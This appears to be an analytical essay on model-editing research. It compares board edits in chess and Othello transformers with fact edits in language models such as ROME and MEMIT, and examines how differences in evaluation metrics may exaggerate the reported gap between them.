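# Comparing board edits in game models with fact edits in language models: do unequal success metrics exaggerate the gap?

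## Board edits, fact edits and the gap reported between them

Model editing changes what a trained neural network treats as true without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have tried it on two families of transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chess and Othello transformers learn a game from written records of moves, and a board edit changes such a model's internal activations so that it acts as if the pieces were in different positions. Language models learn from ordinary text, and a fact edit changes a model's answer about a subject, usually by altering its weights (the numbers set during training). Published board edits largely work, while published fact edits usually change the fact in question but often leave the facts that follow from it unchanged.

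Researchers also grade the two kinds of edit differently. They count a board edit as successful if the model's next moves suit the new position, but they test a fact edit on rewordings of the original question, neighbouring facts that should not change, and multi-hop questions, which require combining the edited fact with at least one other. Some of the reported gap may therefore come from this difference in grading.

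### Next-token prediction, the residual stream and probes

Game models and language models both take a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and assign a probability to every token that might come next. The record of moves in a board game never shows the board, so a model's predictions can reveal whether it keeps track of the position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello games in which each token names the square where a player put a disc. To rule out memorised games, they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of the game tree. The model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. A model this accurate presumably carries some information about where the discs are.

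Researchers look for that information in the residual stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers (MLPs) work within the current token's vector, combining what is there and adding associated facts. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream without erasing it, a researcher who adds or subtracts something partway through changes the input to every later layer.

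To find out what the stream contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the piece on a given square, from the model's activations. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, w is a learned direction and b is a constant. If there are several possible answers, it learns one direction for each. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information, a problem that Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) call the causal gap in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. Researchers usually check whether the model uses the information by editing the activations. If pushing them along w changes the model's moves in the expected way, the model was using that information.

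### How a board edit works

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, of 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games. The input is the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character per token. He trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares, with 13 possible labels (empty, or one of six piece types on either side). The probes label pieces from the point of view of the player to move, so a white pawn on white's turn counts as "my pawn". On games outside the training data, the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a 16-layer model with random weights classified 74.7% correctly.

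Suppose now that white is to move and the model, given the transcript so far, is about to push the pawn on c2 to c3. Karvonen deletes that pawn twice. He removes it from an ordinary chess board that serves as the answer key, and he removes it from the model by taking the "my pawn" direction of the c2 probe, a vector of 512 numbers, and subtracting a multiple of it from the residual stream:

x′ = x − αp

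Here x is the stream at a given layer, p is the probe's vector and α sets the strength of the edit. The transcript is unchanged, so according to its moves the pawn is still on c2. He then samples five new moves from the altered model and checks whether each is legal on the board without the pawn.

Davis and colleagues call the position implied by the transcript the original board and the position the edit is meant to install the target board. The two differ here by a single pawn, but that pawn also affects which moves other pieces can make. In Karvonen's example, the white queen on d3 can move to c2 only on the target board, because on the original board its own pawn is in the way.

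An edit can also move pieces. Davis and colleagues started from a game in which white has moved a pawn to e4 and black has replied with a pawn to d5. Their model assigned 75.8% probability to white capturing the d5 pawn. They then added the vectors for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for black pawns on d5 and e7, which amounts to changing black's reply to e5. In that position, the e4 pawn is blocked. After the edit, the model assigned negligible probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

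Most board edits act on several layers because later layers can undo an edit made at only one, as early work on Othello showed. Li and colleagues used non-linear probes, which offer no single vector to subtract, so they adjusted the activations by gradient descent, in small steps that bring the probe's reading closer to the target board. In one case they traced, an edit flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer flipped it back. The change held only after they repeated the edit higher up. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper. Several layers fill in the board bit by bit while others are already reading from it, so control may require writing in more than one place. In chess, however, Karvonen found that editing one layer of his smaller model could work almost as well as editing four, although the result depended heavily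 on which layer he chose. He also found that removing the c2 pawn had the side effect of making the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct.

### How a fact edit works

Fact editing in language models treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

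They first looked for where a model retrieves such a fact. They ran a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded all its activations. They ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens, then repeated this noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers. This evidence suggests that the fact enters the residual stream while the model is processing "Space Needle", and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt.

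ROME therefore rewrites one feed-forward layer. It treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. The edit takes three steps.

1. Find the key k\* for the subject. Meng and colleagues place short random texts in front of "Space Needle", record the layer's internal activation at the last token of the name, and average the results.
2. Find the value v\* for the new fact. An optimiser searches for the vector that, as the layer's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
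3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the layer's keys over a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse is used in the update to disturb other stored associations as little as possible. The update is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

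Later methods follow the same plan. MEMIT, from the same line of work, spreads its updates over several layers. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the methods after MEMIT refined the update rule or the set of directions in which the weights may move. For example, AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) confines the change to directions that should leave a stored sample of other knowledge untouched.

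None of ROME's three steps optimises for the consequences of an edit. The optimiser targets one completion, "Paris", and the penalty discourages changes to the model's general description of the subject. Whether the model will also place the Space Needle in France, or name the right river when asked what runs through its city, depends on how the rest of the network uses the new vector.

### The reported gap

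Karvonen tested his edit on 5,000 positions. With the edit, 92.0% of the moves sampled from the 16-layer model were legal on the target board, compared with 40.5% without it.

The results for fact edits look worse when the questions go beyond the edited statement. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods changed the edited fact effectively but often missed its "ripple effects" on related facts. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, for instance, his league and country of residence may also have to change. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in 22% of its samples, the edited model stated the new fact, then denied it later in the conversation and settled on neither the new answer nor the old one. In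 one dialogue, an edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When asked about his profession, the model answered that he is a biologist, and its answers about who wrote the book then became confused.

The size of the gap can't be calculated from 92.0% and 22%, because one measures legal moves and the other measures self-contradictions in dialogue. No one seems to have published the comparison either. The contrast is an inference from two separate literatures, though they share researchers such as David Bau, an author of both *Emergent World Representations* and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Beckmann and Queloz come close when they compare factual recall with the Othello board, but their distinction concerns when the information arises, not how well it can be edited. Training fixes the link between a landmark and its city, while the model works out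 the board as it reads the moves.

Researchers on the chess side have, however, remarked on how convenient their setting is. Davis and colleagues point out that a chess position is fully observable, so they can check that an edit is "correct, not merely plausible". Karvonen cautions that a rule-based game lacks the complexity and ambiguity of natural language. Both remarks leave room for the suspicion that board edits look good partly because their tests are kind to them. Spelled out, the suspicion has three premises:

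1. Board edits score well, and fact edits spread badly.
2. Board edits face the easier test.
3. Under equal tests the difference would shrink.

If all three premises hold, the unequal metrics exaggerate the gap. The published results support the first premise, as long as "score well" means scoring well on each field's own tests.

The second is harder to settle. In its favour, Karvonen's test deletes one piece and looks only one move ahead, and an unedited model already passes it two times in five. But unlike the simplest fact test, it also requires the model to follow a consequence of the edit. The queen on d3 can move to c2 once the pawn is gone, and nobody wrote that into the model. Asking an edited language model where the Space Needle is tests only the statement that the edit installed. The next-move test may therefore be closer to a ripple test than to a repetition of the edited fact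 in what it requires of the model.

The third premise does not follow from the second. Board edits may have been given an easy test but still be able to pass a hard one, in which case the gap would remain under equal tests. Fact edits could even do better than board edits. A board edit changes one run of the model, whereas a fact edit stays in the weights, so if the edited item were tested later, or by another route, the new fact might still be in place while the deleted pawn was back on c2.

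## How to read a board-edit score

Researchers score board edits by the model's predictions for the next move after the edit. Chess researchers use two metrics. The legal-move rate is the share of sampled moves that are legal on the target board, and legal move probability mass (LMPM) is the total probability that the model gives to next tokens that can form part of a legal move on that board. Othello researchers use top-N set error, which compares the model's N most likely moves with the complete list of N legal moves. This metric is much stricter, yet Othello edits do better on it than chess edits do on theirs.

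### Legal-move rate

After deleting the piece the model was about to move, Karvonen samples five new moves at temperature 1, which means in proportion to the model's own probabilities. The edit raised the legal-move rate from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

A rate of 92.0% doesn't mean that 92.0% of the edits worked. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, a blog post on the same experiment, Karvonen describes an edit as successful if all five moves are legal. His published rate pools the moves from every position instead, so it leaves the number of successful edits open. If 92% of moves are legal, the average position produces 0.4 illegal moves out of five. Three cases show what that allows:

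- If the illegal moves all came from the same positions, five at a time, 8% of positions would fail and 92% would pass.
- If they were spread as thinly as possible, one to a position, 40% of positions would fail and 60% would pass.
- If every move had the same independent 92% chance of being legal, the share of positions with five legal moves would be 0.92⁵, or about 66%.

Some positions are surely harder than others, so illegal moves would cluster in the hard ones and push the true share above 66%. The same calculation for the 8-layer model gives a range of 52% to 90%, with 60% if moves are independent.

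The model can also pass the test without accounting for most consequences of the edit. In the example of the c2 pawn, it doesn't have to play the queen's new move from d3 to c2, because any move by another piece that was legal before the edit will usually pass. It only has to stop moving the deleted pawn, and Karvonen attributes the unedited model's low score mainly to such moves.

### Legal move probability mass

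LMPM measures nearly the same quantity without sampling. At temperature 1, the chance that a sampled move is legal equals the total probability of all legal moves, so Karvonen's five draws give a rough estimate of that total in each position. Davis and colleagues add up the probabilities directly. For a board B, they define

P(y | B) = Σ y_v, summed over every token v that can form part of a legal move on B

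Here y is the model's output and y_v is the probability it gives to token v. A score of 1 means all the probability is on legal tokens. Across 498,058 interventions, the mean score on the target board after a probe edit was 0.888, with a standard deviation of 0.19. In another 403,848 cases, the unedited model scored 0.410 on the target board, very close to the 40.5% and 41.0% that Karvonen found with different models.

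The two metrics cover different amounts of a move. Karvonen samples complete moves. Davis and colleagues' model writes a move as two tokens, the start square and the end square, with a third if a pawn is promoted, and LMPM scores only one of them. That token is normally the start square, because the researchers delete the piece on the square the model picks and discard the rare cases where that square is empty. LMPM therefore covers the model's choice of piece but not where the piece goes.

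A start square counts as legal if the piece on it has any legal move. In Karvonen's example, d3 is a legal start square both before and after the c2 pawn disappears, because the queen there has other moves. LMPM would not register that the queen can now reach c2, or count an error if the model chose the queen and then moved it to an illegal square.

A crude trick could also score well on this test: leave the model's internal board alone, bar the model from choosing the deleted piece's square, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Davis and colleagues report that the unedited model gives about 60% of its probability to its most likely move. The 41.0% that stays legal on the target board is therefore almost all of the rest, and the trick would score close to 1, higher than the actual edit. It would do nearly as well on Karvonen's test. High scores on either metric show that the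 model has stopped moving the piece, but they are weaker evidence that its predictions reflect the other consequences of the piece's absence.

Results outside the headline scores give better evidence that a board edit does more than ban one move. Some of the moves that Karvonen sampled after the edit were illegal on the original board, where the destination squares were still occupied. Davis and colleagues' pawn swap, tested on a single position, also changed the moves available to a piece they had not edited.

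Davis and colleagues report an 88% success rate for their probe edits, but the 0.888 is an average of probabilities, with no threshold for counting a single edit as a success. The mean is only 0.11 below the maximum while the standard deviation is 0.19, so the scores must have a long lower tail, with many edits close to 1 and some far below the mean. Scores also vary by square. Edits that deleted a black bishop scored substantially lower on b7 than on b6, although b7 supplied far more of the cases.

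### Top-N set error

An Othello move is a single square and a single token, so a next-token test always covers a whole move. Li and colleagues score the whole set of legal moves rather than just one. Each of their cases consists of a partial game, one square, and a new state for that square, such as a disc flipped from white to black. They work out the N legal moves on the board with that change, then take the N squares that the edited model rates most probable. An illegal square among those N is a false positive, and a legal square missing from them is a false negative. The error is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives.

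Li and colleagues chose this test over a simpler one that checks only the model's top move. They explain that the model's top move is almost always legal, and that the edits change the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average. Most moves that are legal before an edit are still legal after it, so an unedited model would often pass the simpler test by luck.

The test used 1,000 cases with target boards that legal play can reach, called natural, and 1,000 with boards that it can't reach, called unnatural. The unnatural boards can't have appeared in training, so success on them is harder to explain by memory. The edited model made an average of 0.12 errors on natural boards and 0.06 on unnatural ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the unedited model.

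We can infer more about individual cases from these averages than from the chess scores. Both lists contain N squares, so each illegal square in the model's list takes the place of a legal one. There are therefore as many false positives as false negatives, and any case with a mistake has at least two errors. With an average of 0.12 errors per case, at most 0.12 / 2 = 6% of cases can contain a mistake. The edited model therefore got the entire legal set right in at least 94% of natural cases and, by the same calculation, at least 97% of unnatural ones.

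*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) repeated the test on the same model with a simpler edit. Li and colleagues had needed non-linear probes because they labelled discs as black or white. Linear probes worked once Nanda and colleagues labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. They flipped or erased a disc by adding a probe vector to the residual stream. Flipping left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing, which Li and colleagues had not tried, left 0.02.

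| Test | What it scores | Edited | Unedited | Cases passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-move rate, 16-layer model (Karvonen) | Five complete moves | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60% to 92% |
| LMPM (Davis and colleagues) | One token, normally the start square | 0.888 | 0.410 | No pass mark |
| Top-N set error, flipped disc, natural boards (Li and colleagues) | All legal moves | 0.12 | 2.68 | At least 94% |
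| Top-N set error, flipped disc, unnatural boards (Li and colleagues) | All legal moves | 0.06 | 2.59 | At least 97% |
| Top-N set error, flipped disc, linear edit (Nanda and colleagues) | All legal moves | 0.10 | 2.723 | At least 95% |
| Top-N set error, erased disc, linear edit (Nanda and colleagues) | All legal moves | 0.02 | 2.73 | At least 99% |

To score well on the Othello test, a model has to compute how an edit changes the legal moves, so banning one move isn't enough. A player can only place a disc on an empty square, so when an edit flips a disc, the legal moves change only on other squares. Those changes follow from the rules for capturing discs, and the researchers don't write any of them into the model.

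The metric also separates strong edits from weaker ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the model tracks which discs the latest move flipped. When they edited the board by subtracting that "flipped" signal, the average error was 0.486, compared with 1.686 without an edit. An average error of 0.486 guarantees a fully correct set of legal moves in only about 76% of cases.

They used the same test to check whether the model still uses its board representation late in the game. From about the middle of the game, the model often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may be using shortcuts that don't need every disc. If it used only those shortcuts, editing the board should have little effect. In 1,000 late positions, however, the edit reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112.

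Top-N set error is lenient in one respect, because the scorer supplies N. The model doesn't have to show how many legal moves there are, and a legal move that ranks barely above an illegal one earns full credit. Li and colleagues also compared the model's output with an even spread of probability over the legal moves, which penalises such near misses, and found a similar trend.

### Why the chess models can't take the Othello test

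The full-set test works only if a low probability means that the model treats a move as illegal. That holds for the Othello model because its training games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as learning this uniform distribution.

A chess position may allow thirty legal moves, but players seriously consider only three or four, and a model that predicts human games gives the rest very little probability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that this kind of training doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. If researchers compared such a model's top thirty moves with the thirty legal ones, it could fail on an unedited board even if it represented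 the position perfectly. Karvonen, and Davis and colleagues, trained their models on human games from Lichess, so they could only test whether the moves their models favoured were legal.

Chess allows the stricter test of scoring a model on the full set of legal moves, but the training data is an obstacle. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess transformers on random games. They trained others to assign equal probability, first to the squares of all movable pieces and then to the legal destinations of the chosen piece. Researchers could apply board edits to models like these and run the stricter test.

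The Othello results come from an unusually favourable model, one trained on random games. Its top move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for another model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Karvonen notes that earlier attempts to edit an Othello model trained on human games had gone poorly. He suspected that the dataset of about 130,000 games was too small, and trained his chess models on 120 times as many. The Othello scores therefore show what board edits can do when a model has learned the rules almost perfectly and has no strategy to learn.

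It is reasonable to suspect that board edits in chess look good because the test is easy, since a model can pass by avoiding one piece. That suspicion is much less reasonable for Othello, where the model must find every legal move on the new board and does so in at least 94% of cases.

### Choices that raise or lower the scores

Both chess teams delete only the piece that the model is about to move. Karvonen explains in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that if he deleted a random piece, most of the existing moves would stay legal and the model would probably not have chosen that piece anyway. An unedited model would then score well, and the test would reveal little. Deleting the piece about to move lowers the unedited score to about 41%. The headline chess scores therefore cover only the removal of one piece belonging to the player to move. They don't measure how well researchers can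 add a piece, move one, or change the opponent's position.

The choice of positions probably helps too. Davis and colleagues edited at fixed points up to the 35th token, which falls around the ninth move. Pieces are often still on their starting squares at that stage, and those squares supplied the most cases. A model also sees openings more often in training than any other part of chess.

The researchers also had to choose which layers to edit. Karvonen edited layers 4 to 7 of his smaller model and every second layer from 5 to 13 of the larger one, and he reports the best results he obtained. His results for edits to a single layer of the smaller model show how much the choice matters:

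| Layer edited | Legal moves on target board | Change from the unedited 41.0%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

An edit to either of the first two layers does more harm than good, and an edit to the last layer does almost nothing. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Othello. The early layers have not yet formed a reliable board, and an edit to the deepest layers leaves too few layers for the model to recompute its moves. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers, starting at layer 4.

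Strength matters as much as location. Karvonen found that if he subtracted too little of the piece vector, the model made the same illegal moves as before, and if he subtracted too much, it produced random characters. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured the range in between. They deleted pieces in 500 games and varied the strength, η, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, where η = 1 makes the added vector as long as the model's own normalised activation vector. At a well-chosen strength such as 0.3, mean LMPM was about 92%. Outside a narrow range it fell sharply, except on the first move, where too much strength did little damage. They put the centre of the usable range at

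H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

where x is the move number. This gives about 0.56 on the first move, 0.39 on the second, and close to 0.3 from the fifth onwards. The later study by Davis and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. A strength above the centre of the range for most moves may be one reason why its mean was 0.888 and not 0.92, although the two studies also used different samples.

Karvonen estimated how much using a fixed strength lowers the score by trying a range of strengths in each position. About 98% of the time, he found one that led to legal moves. This suggests that many of the failures at the fixed strength, which scored 92.0%, came from the wrong strength and not from a missing or unusable record of the board. The 98% is an upper bound, however, because he chose each strength by checking whether the resulting moves were legal, and repeated attempts give a model more chances to produce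 legal moves by luck. He also tried a rule that doesn't need this check, setting the strength so that the probe's score for the deleted piece reached a fixed target. It did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using the same strength everywhere.

Researchers also chose the form of the edit by trial. In chess, Karvonen got lower scores when he added the vector for an empty square as well as subtracting the piece's vector. Gradient descent, which Li and colleagues had used, did no better. In Othello, however, Nanda and colleagues erased discs almost perfectly by adding the vector for an empty square. Li and colleagues, also working on Othello, tried a penalty meant to keep an edit from changing other squares. As they raised its weight, the average error varied irregularly between 0.19 and 0.77, compared with 0.22 without the penalty.

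Reporting the best of several settings raises the scores, though probably not by much when there are only a few settings and thousands of positions. Using one strength for every position lowers them, by up to 6 points if Karvonen's 98% is a fair guide. The larger risk is in applying the results to a new chess model, where an edit at an arbitrary layer and strength could easily do worse than no edit.

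### Controls for the size and content of the edit

A large enough push to a model's activations might change its top move regardless of direction. Davis and colleagues tested this by adding random vectors of the same length as their probe vectors. The top move stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with the random vectors, but in only 0.05% with the probe vectors. The random vectors also barely changed the total probability on moves that were legal on the original board, which was 0.9969 without any edit. The probe vectors' effect therefore depends on their direction, and their size alone explains almost none of it.

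This control doesn't show that the vector has to be the right one for that piece and square. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, and a random direction in a space that large barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. Subtracting the vector for a different piece would be a harder test, since the model should use that direction too. If that subtraction disrupted the favourite move just as often, the probe edit would look much less precise.

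Davis and colleagues also compared their edit with patching, which uses activations from one run of a model in another. They took the activations from six tokens later in the same game and added them at the same strength as the probe vector. The patched model gave a mean probability of 0.550 to legal moves on the original board and 0.620 to legal moves on the later one, so it followed neither position well. They attribute this to patches carrying too much information, and say that random vectors carry too little.

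However, the comparison put patching at a disadvantage. The patch mixed the later activations with the existing ones instead of replacing them, so the model received parts of two positions at once. Six tokens are normally three single moves, so the later activations also came from the other player's turn. A patch that replaced the activations and kept the same player to move might have done considerably better.

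Balogh and Jelasity raise a more basic doubt about whether chess models use the board that probes find. They found that the changes to the activations that would improve a probe's reading of the board were almost unrelated in direction to those that would improve the model's prediction of the next move. They also steered games towards positions where the probe misread the board, but this was a poor way to make the model play illegal moves. They conclude that in most of their models, the board read by the probe has no causal effect on the choice of move.

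Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. Karvonen's edit to that layer raised the share of legal moves only from 41.0% to 42.5%, while his edit to the fifth layer raised it to 85.5%. Both results make sense if the model uses its record of the board in the middle layers and has largely computed its move before the last one. If so, Balogh and Jelasity's finding is a good reason not to choose a layer to edit just because a probe is accurate there, but it doesn't undermine edits to earlier layers.

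## How to read a fact-edit score

Most tests of fact edits come in lenient and strict versions, and the choice of version can affect the score more than the choice of editing method. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) graded edits to Meta's language model Llama 3 with both versions of one test. After 1,000 edits by the same method, 72.7% of neighbouring facts survived under the lenient version and 31.0% under the strict one.

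### Efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores

The best-known test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME. It consists of false facts to write into a model, each with prompts for testing the result. For the Space Needle edit, call the old object o (Seattle) and the new object o\* (Paris), and let P(o | x) be the probability that the edited model gives to o after the prompt x. The three standard scores are averages over many edits:

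- Efficacy = average of 1[P(o\* | x) > P(o | x)], where x is the prompt used for the edit, "The Space Needle is in the city of".
- Paraphrase score = average of 1[P(o\* | x′) > P(o | x′)], where x′ is a rewording, such as "The Space Needle can be found in".
- Neighbourhood score = average of 1[P(o | n) > P(o\* | n)], where n is a prompt about another subject with the same old object, such as "Pike Place Market is in the city of".

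The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

All three scores are lenient because they compare only two answers. If an edited model gives Paris a probability of 2%, Seattle 1% and Tacoma 60%, it would answer "Tacoma", but the edit still passes because Paris ranks above Seattle. On the neighbourhood score, a model that now places Pike Place Market in Portland passes as long as it ranks Seattle above Paris.

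A model that has lost all its knowledge should pass about half the time by chance. Park and colleagues' results for MEND, an older method that trains a separate network to produce the edits, fit this pattern. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 52.7% for efficacy, 53.1% for paraphrases and 48.4% for neighbouring facts.

The strict version requires each token of the right answer to be the model's most likely next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. On this version, the same MEND edits scored 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.3%. The table gives both versions for five methods, including Park and colleagues' own, SUIT. Each method made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100.

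| Method | Efficacy, lenient / strict | Paraphrase, lenient / strict | Neighbourhood, lenient / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 52.7% / 0.0% | 53.1% / 0.0% | 48.4% / 1.3% |
| ROME | 67.1% / 0.0% | 65.5% / 0.2% | 49.4% / 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 90.8% / 76.2% | 88.8% / 74.0% | 71.1% / 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7% / 97.3% | 94.1% / 88.7% | 72.7% / 31.0% |
| SUIT | 100.0% / 99.7% | 90.8% / 90.3% | 84.4% / 74.2% |

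For the methods that still work after 1,000 edits, the lenient test overstates efficacy only slightly, except for MEMIT. It overstates the survival of neighbouring facts much more. It can also miss a decline. When Park and colleagues increased the number of edits to 5,000, SUIT's strict scores fell by 32.1 points for paraphrases and 54.7 for neighbouring facts, while its lenient scores fell by only 1.8 and 1.2 points.

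ROME's scores of zero occur because edits accumulate in the same model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made each edit on a fresh copy of Llama 3, using a corrected version of ROME. By the usual scoring, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy on CounterFact and MEMIT reached 99.8%. These methods became known for such near-perfect results. MEMIT's score also depends on batch size. In Park and colleagues' experiment, it fell to 0.0% when they made the same 1,000 edits in batches of 10 or one at a time. A fact-edit score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits and the batch size.

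To measure an edit's effect, we also need the unedited model's score. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for Llama 3 on a version of CounterFact, alongside the scores after 2,000 edits made in a single batch.

| Llama 3 on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 10.5% | 89.3% |
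| MEMIT | 97.4% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |

The new facts are false, so the unedited model seldom gives them a higher probability than the true ones. Almost all of MEMIT's efficacy score is therefore a gain over the unedited model. Its neighbourhood score is only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, which suggests that the edits did almost no damage to neighbouring facts.

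Park and colleagues' CounterFact table also has a row for the unedited model, but its scores are 0%, 0% and 100% by design, because they kept only facts the model answered correctly before any edit. This makes later losses easy to see, but the row doesn't show how an unedited model would score on the full dataset.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Teacher forcing means scoring each token of an answer with the correct earlier tokens supplied. In autoregressive decoding, which is how people actually use a language model, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, right or wrong. The difference matters most when a score gives credit for part of an answer:

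token accuracy = (1/T) Σ 1[y_t is the model's most likely token after x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}]

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the correct answer, and the sum runs over all T of them. Liu and colleagues use the example of an edit that changes where Watts Humphrey works, from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit has failed completely and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. Teacher forcing then works as follows:

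1. The model reads "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" Its most likely first token is "Illinois", which is wrong.
2. The scoring program supplies "Massachusetts" in its place. The model's most likely next token is "Institute", which is right.
3. The program supplies "Institute", and the model predicts "of". Right again.
4. The program supplies "of", and the model predicts "Technology", also right.

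The failed edit scores 75%. Autoregressive decoding would give the same score, because "Illinois Institute of Technology" also matches the target in three places out of four. But if the model wrote "Boston University" instead, it would score 0% under autoregressive decoding and could still score 75% under teacher forcing.

If the whole answer has to be right, teacher forcing (supplying the correct earlier tokens) makes no difference, provided that the model always writes its most likely token. As long as its choices are correct, the model writes the same text that teacher forcing would supply, and a single wrong choice fails the answer either way. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't inflate Park and colleagues' strict scores, even though their formula uses it.

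Partial credit is common on ZsRE, another widely used set of questions. Liu and colleagues found that unedited Llama 3 scored 38.1% for efficacy on ZsRE, compared with 7.6% on CounterFact. Unlike CounterFact, ZsRE is not built from false facts, so the model may answer some of its questions correctly before any edit. But because of partial credit, a score of 38.1% doesn't mean that the model answered 38.1% of the questions correctly.

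#### What changes when the model writes its own answer

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether high editing scores would hold up in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used edits to insert correct answers that the models had got wrong. They tested six editing methods on three language models, and included ZsRE and CounterFact so that they could separate the difficulty of the new questions from the effect of the scoring. They then scored every edit in two ways:

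| | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | The question after a task instruction |
| Earlier answer tokens | Supplied by the scoring program | Written by the model |
| End of the answer | Cut at the length of the correct answer | Wherever the model stops |
| Grade | Share of matching tokens | Right or wrong, judged by another language model |

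Average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Scores also fell sharply on the two older datasets, so the difficulty of QAEdit can't be the main cause.

However, these averages make the older methods look worse than they were. They include GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module and scored below 4% on every dataset under the question-answering test. On CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT fell from 96–100% to 80–89%. Their paraphrase scores there rose on two of the three models. With Llama 3, for example, ROME's went from 42.2% to 49.1%. This may be because a model writing freely can reach the right answer after a few other words, which a token-by-token comparison would mark as wrong.

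Yang and colleagues also took the changes apart, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3. The table adds the changes one after another.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| With a task instruction | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| And the model's own earlier tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| And a judgement of the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| And no cut at the correct length | 55.6% | 52.9% |

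Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points and MEMIT's by 12.1. Letting the answer continue without a cutoff lowered them by 22.7 and 17.5 points. Without the task instruction, the difference between the two effects was even greater. ROME's score fell only 1.8 points when the model's own tokens replaced teacher forcing, but it halved, from 95.4% to 47.8%, when the answer had no cutoff.

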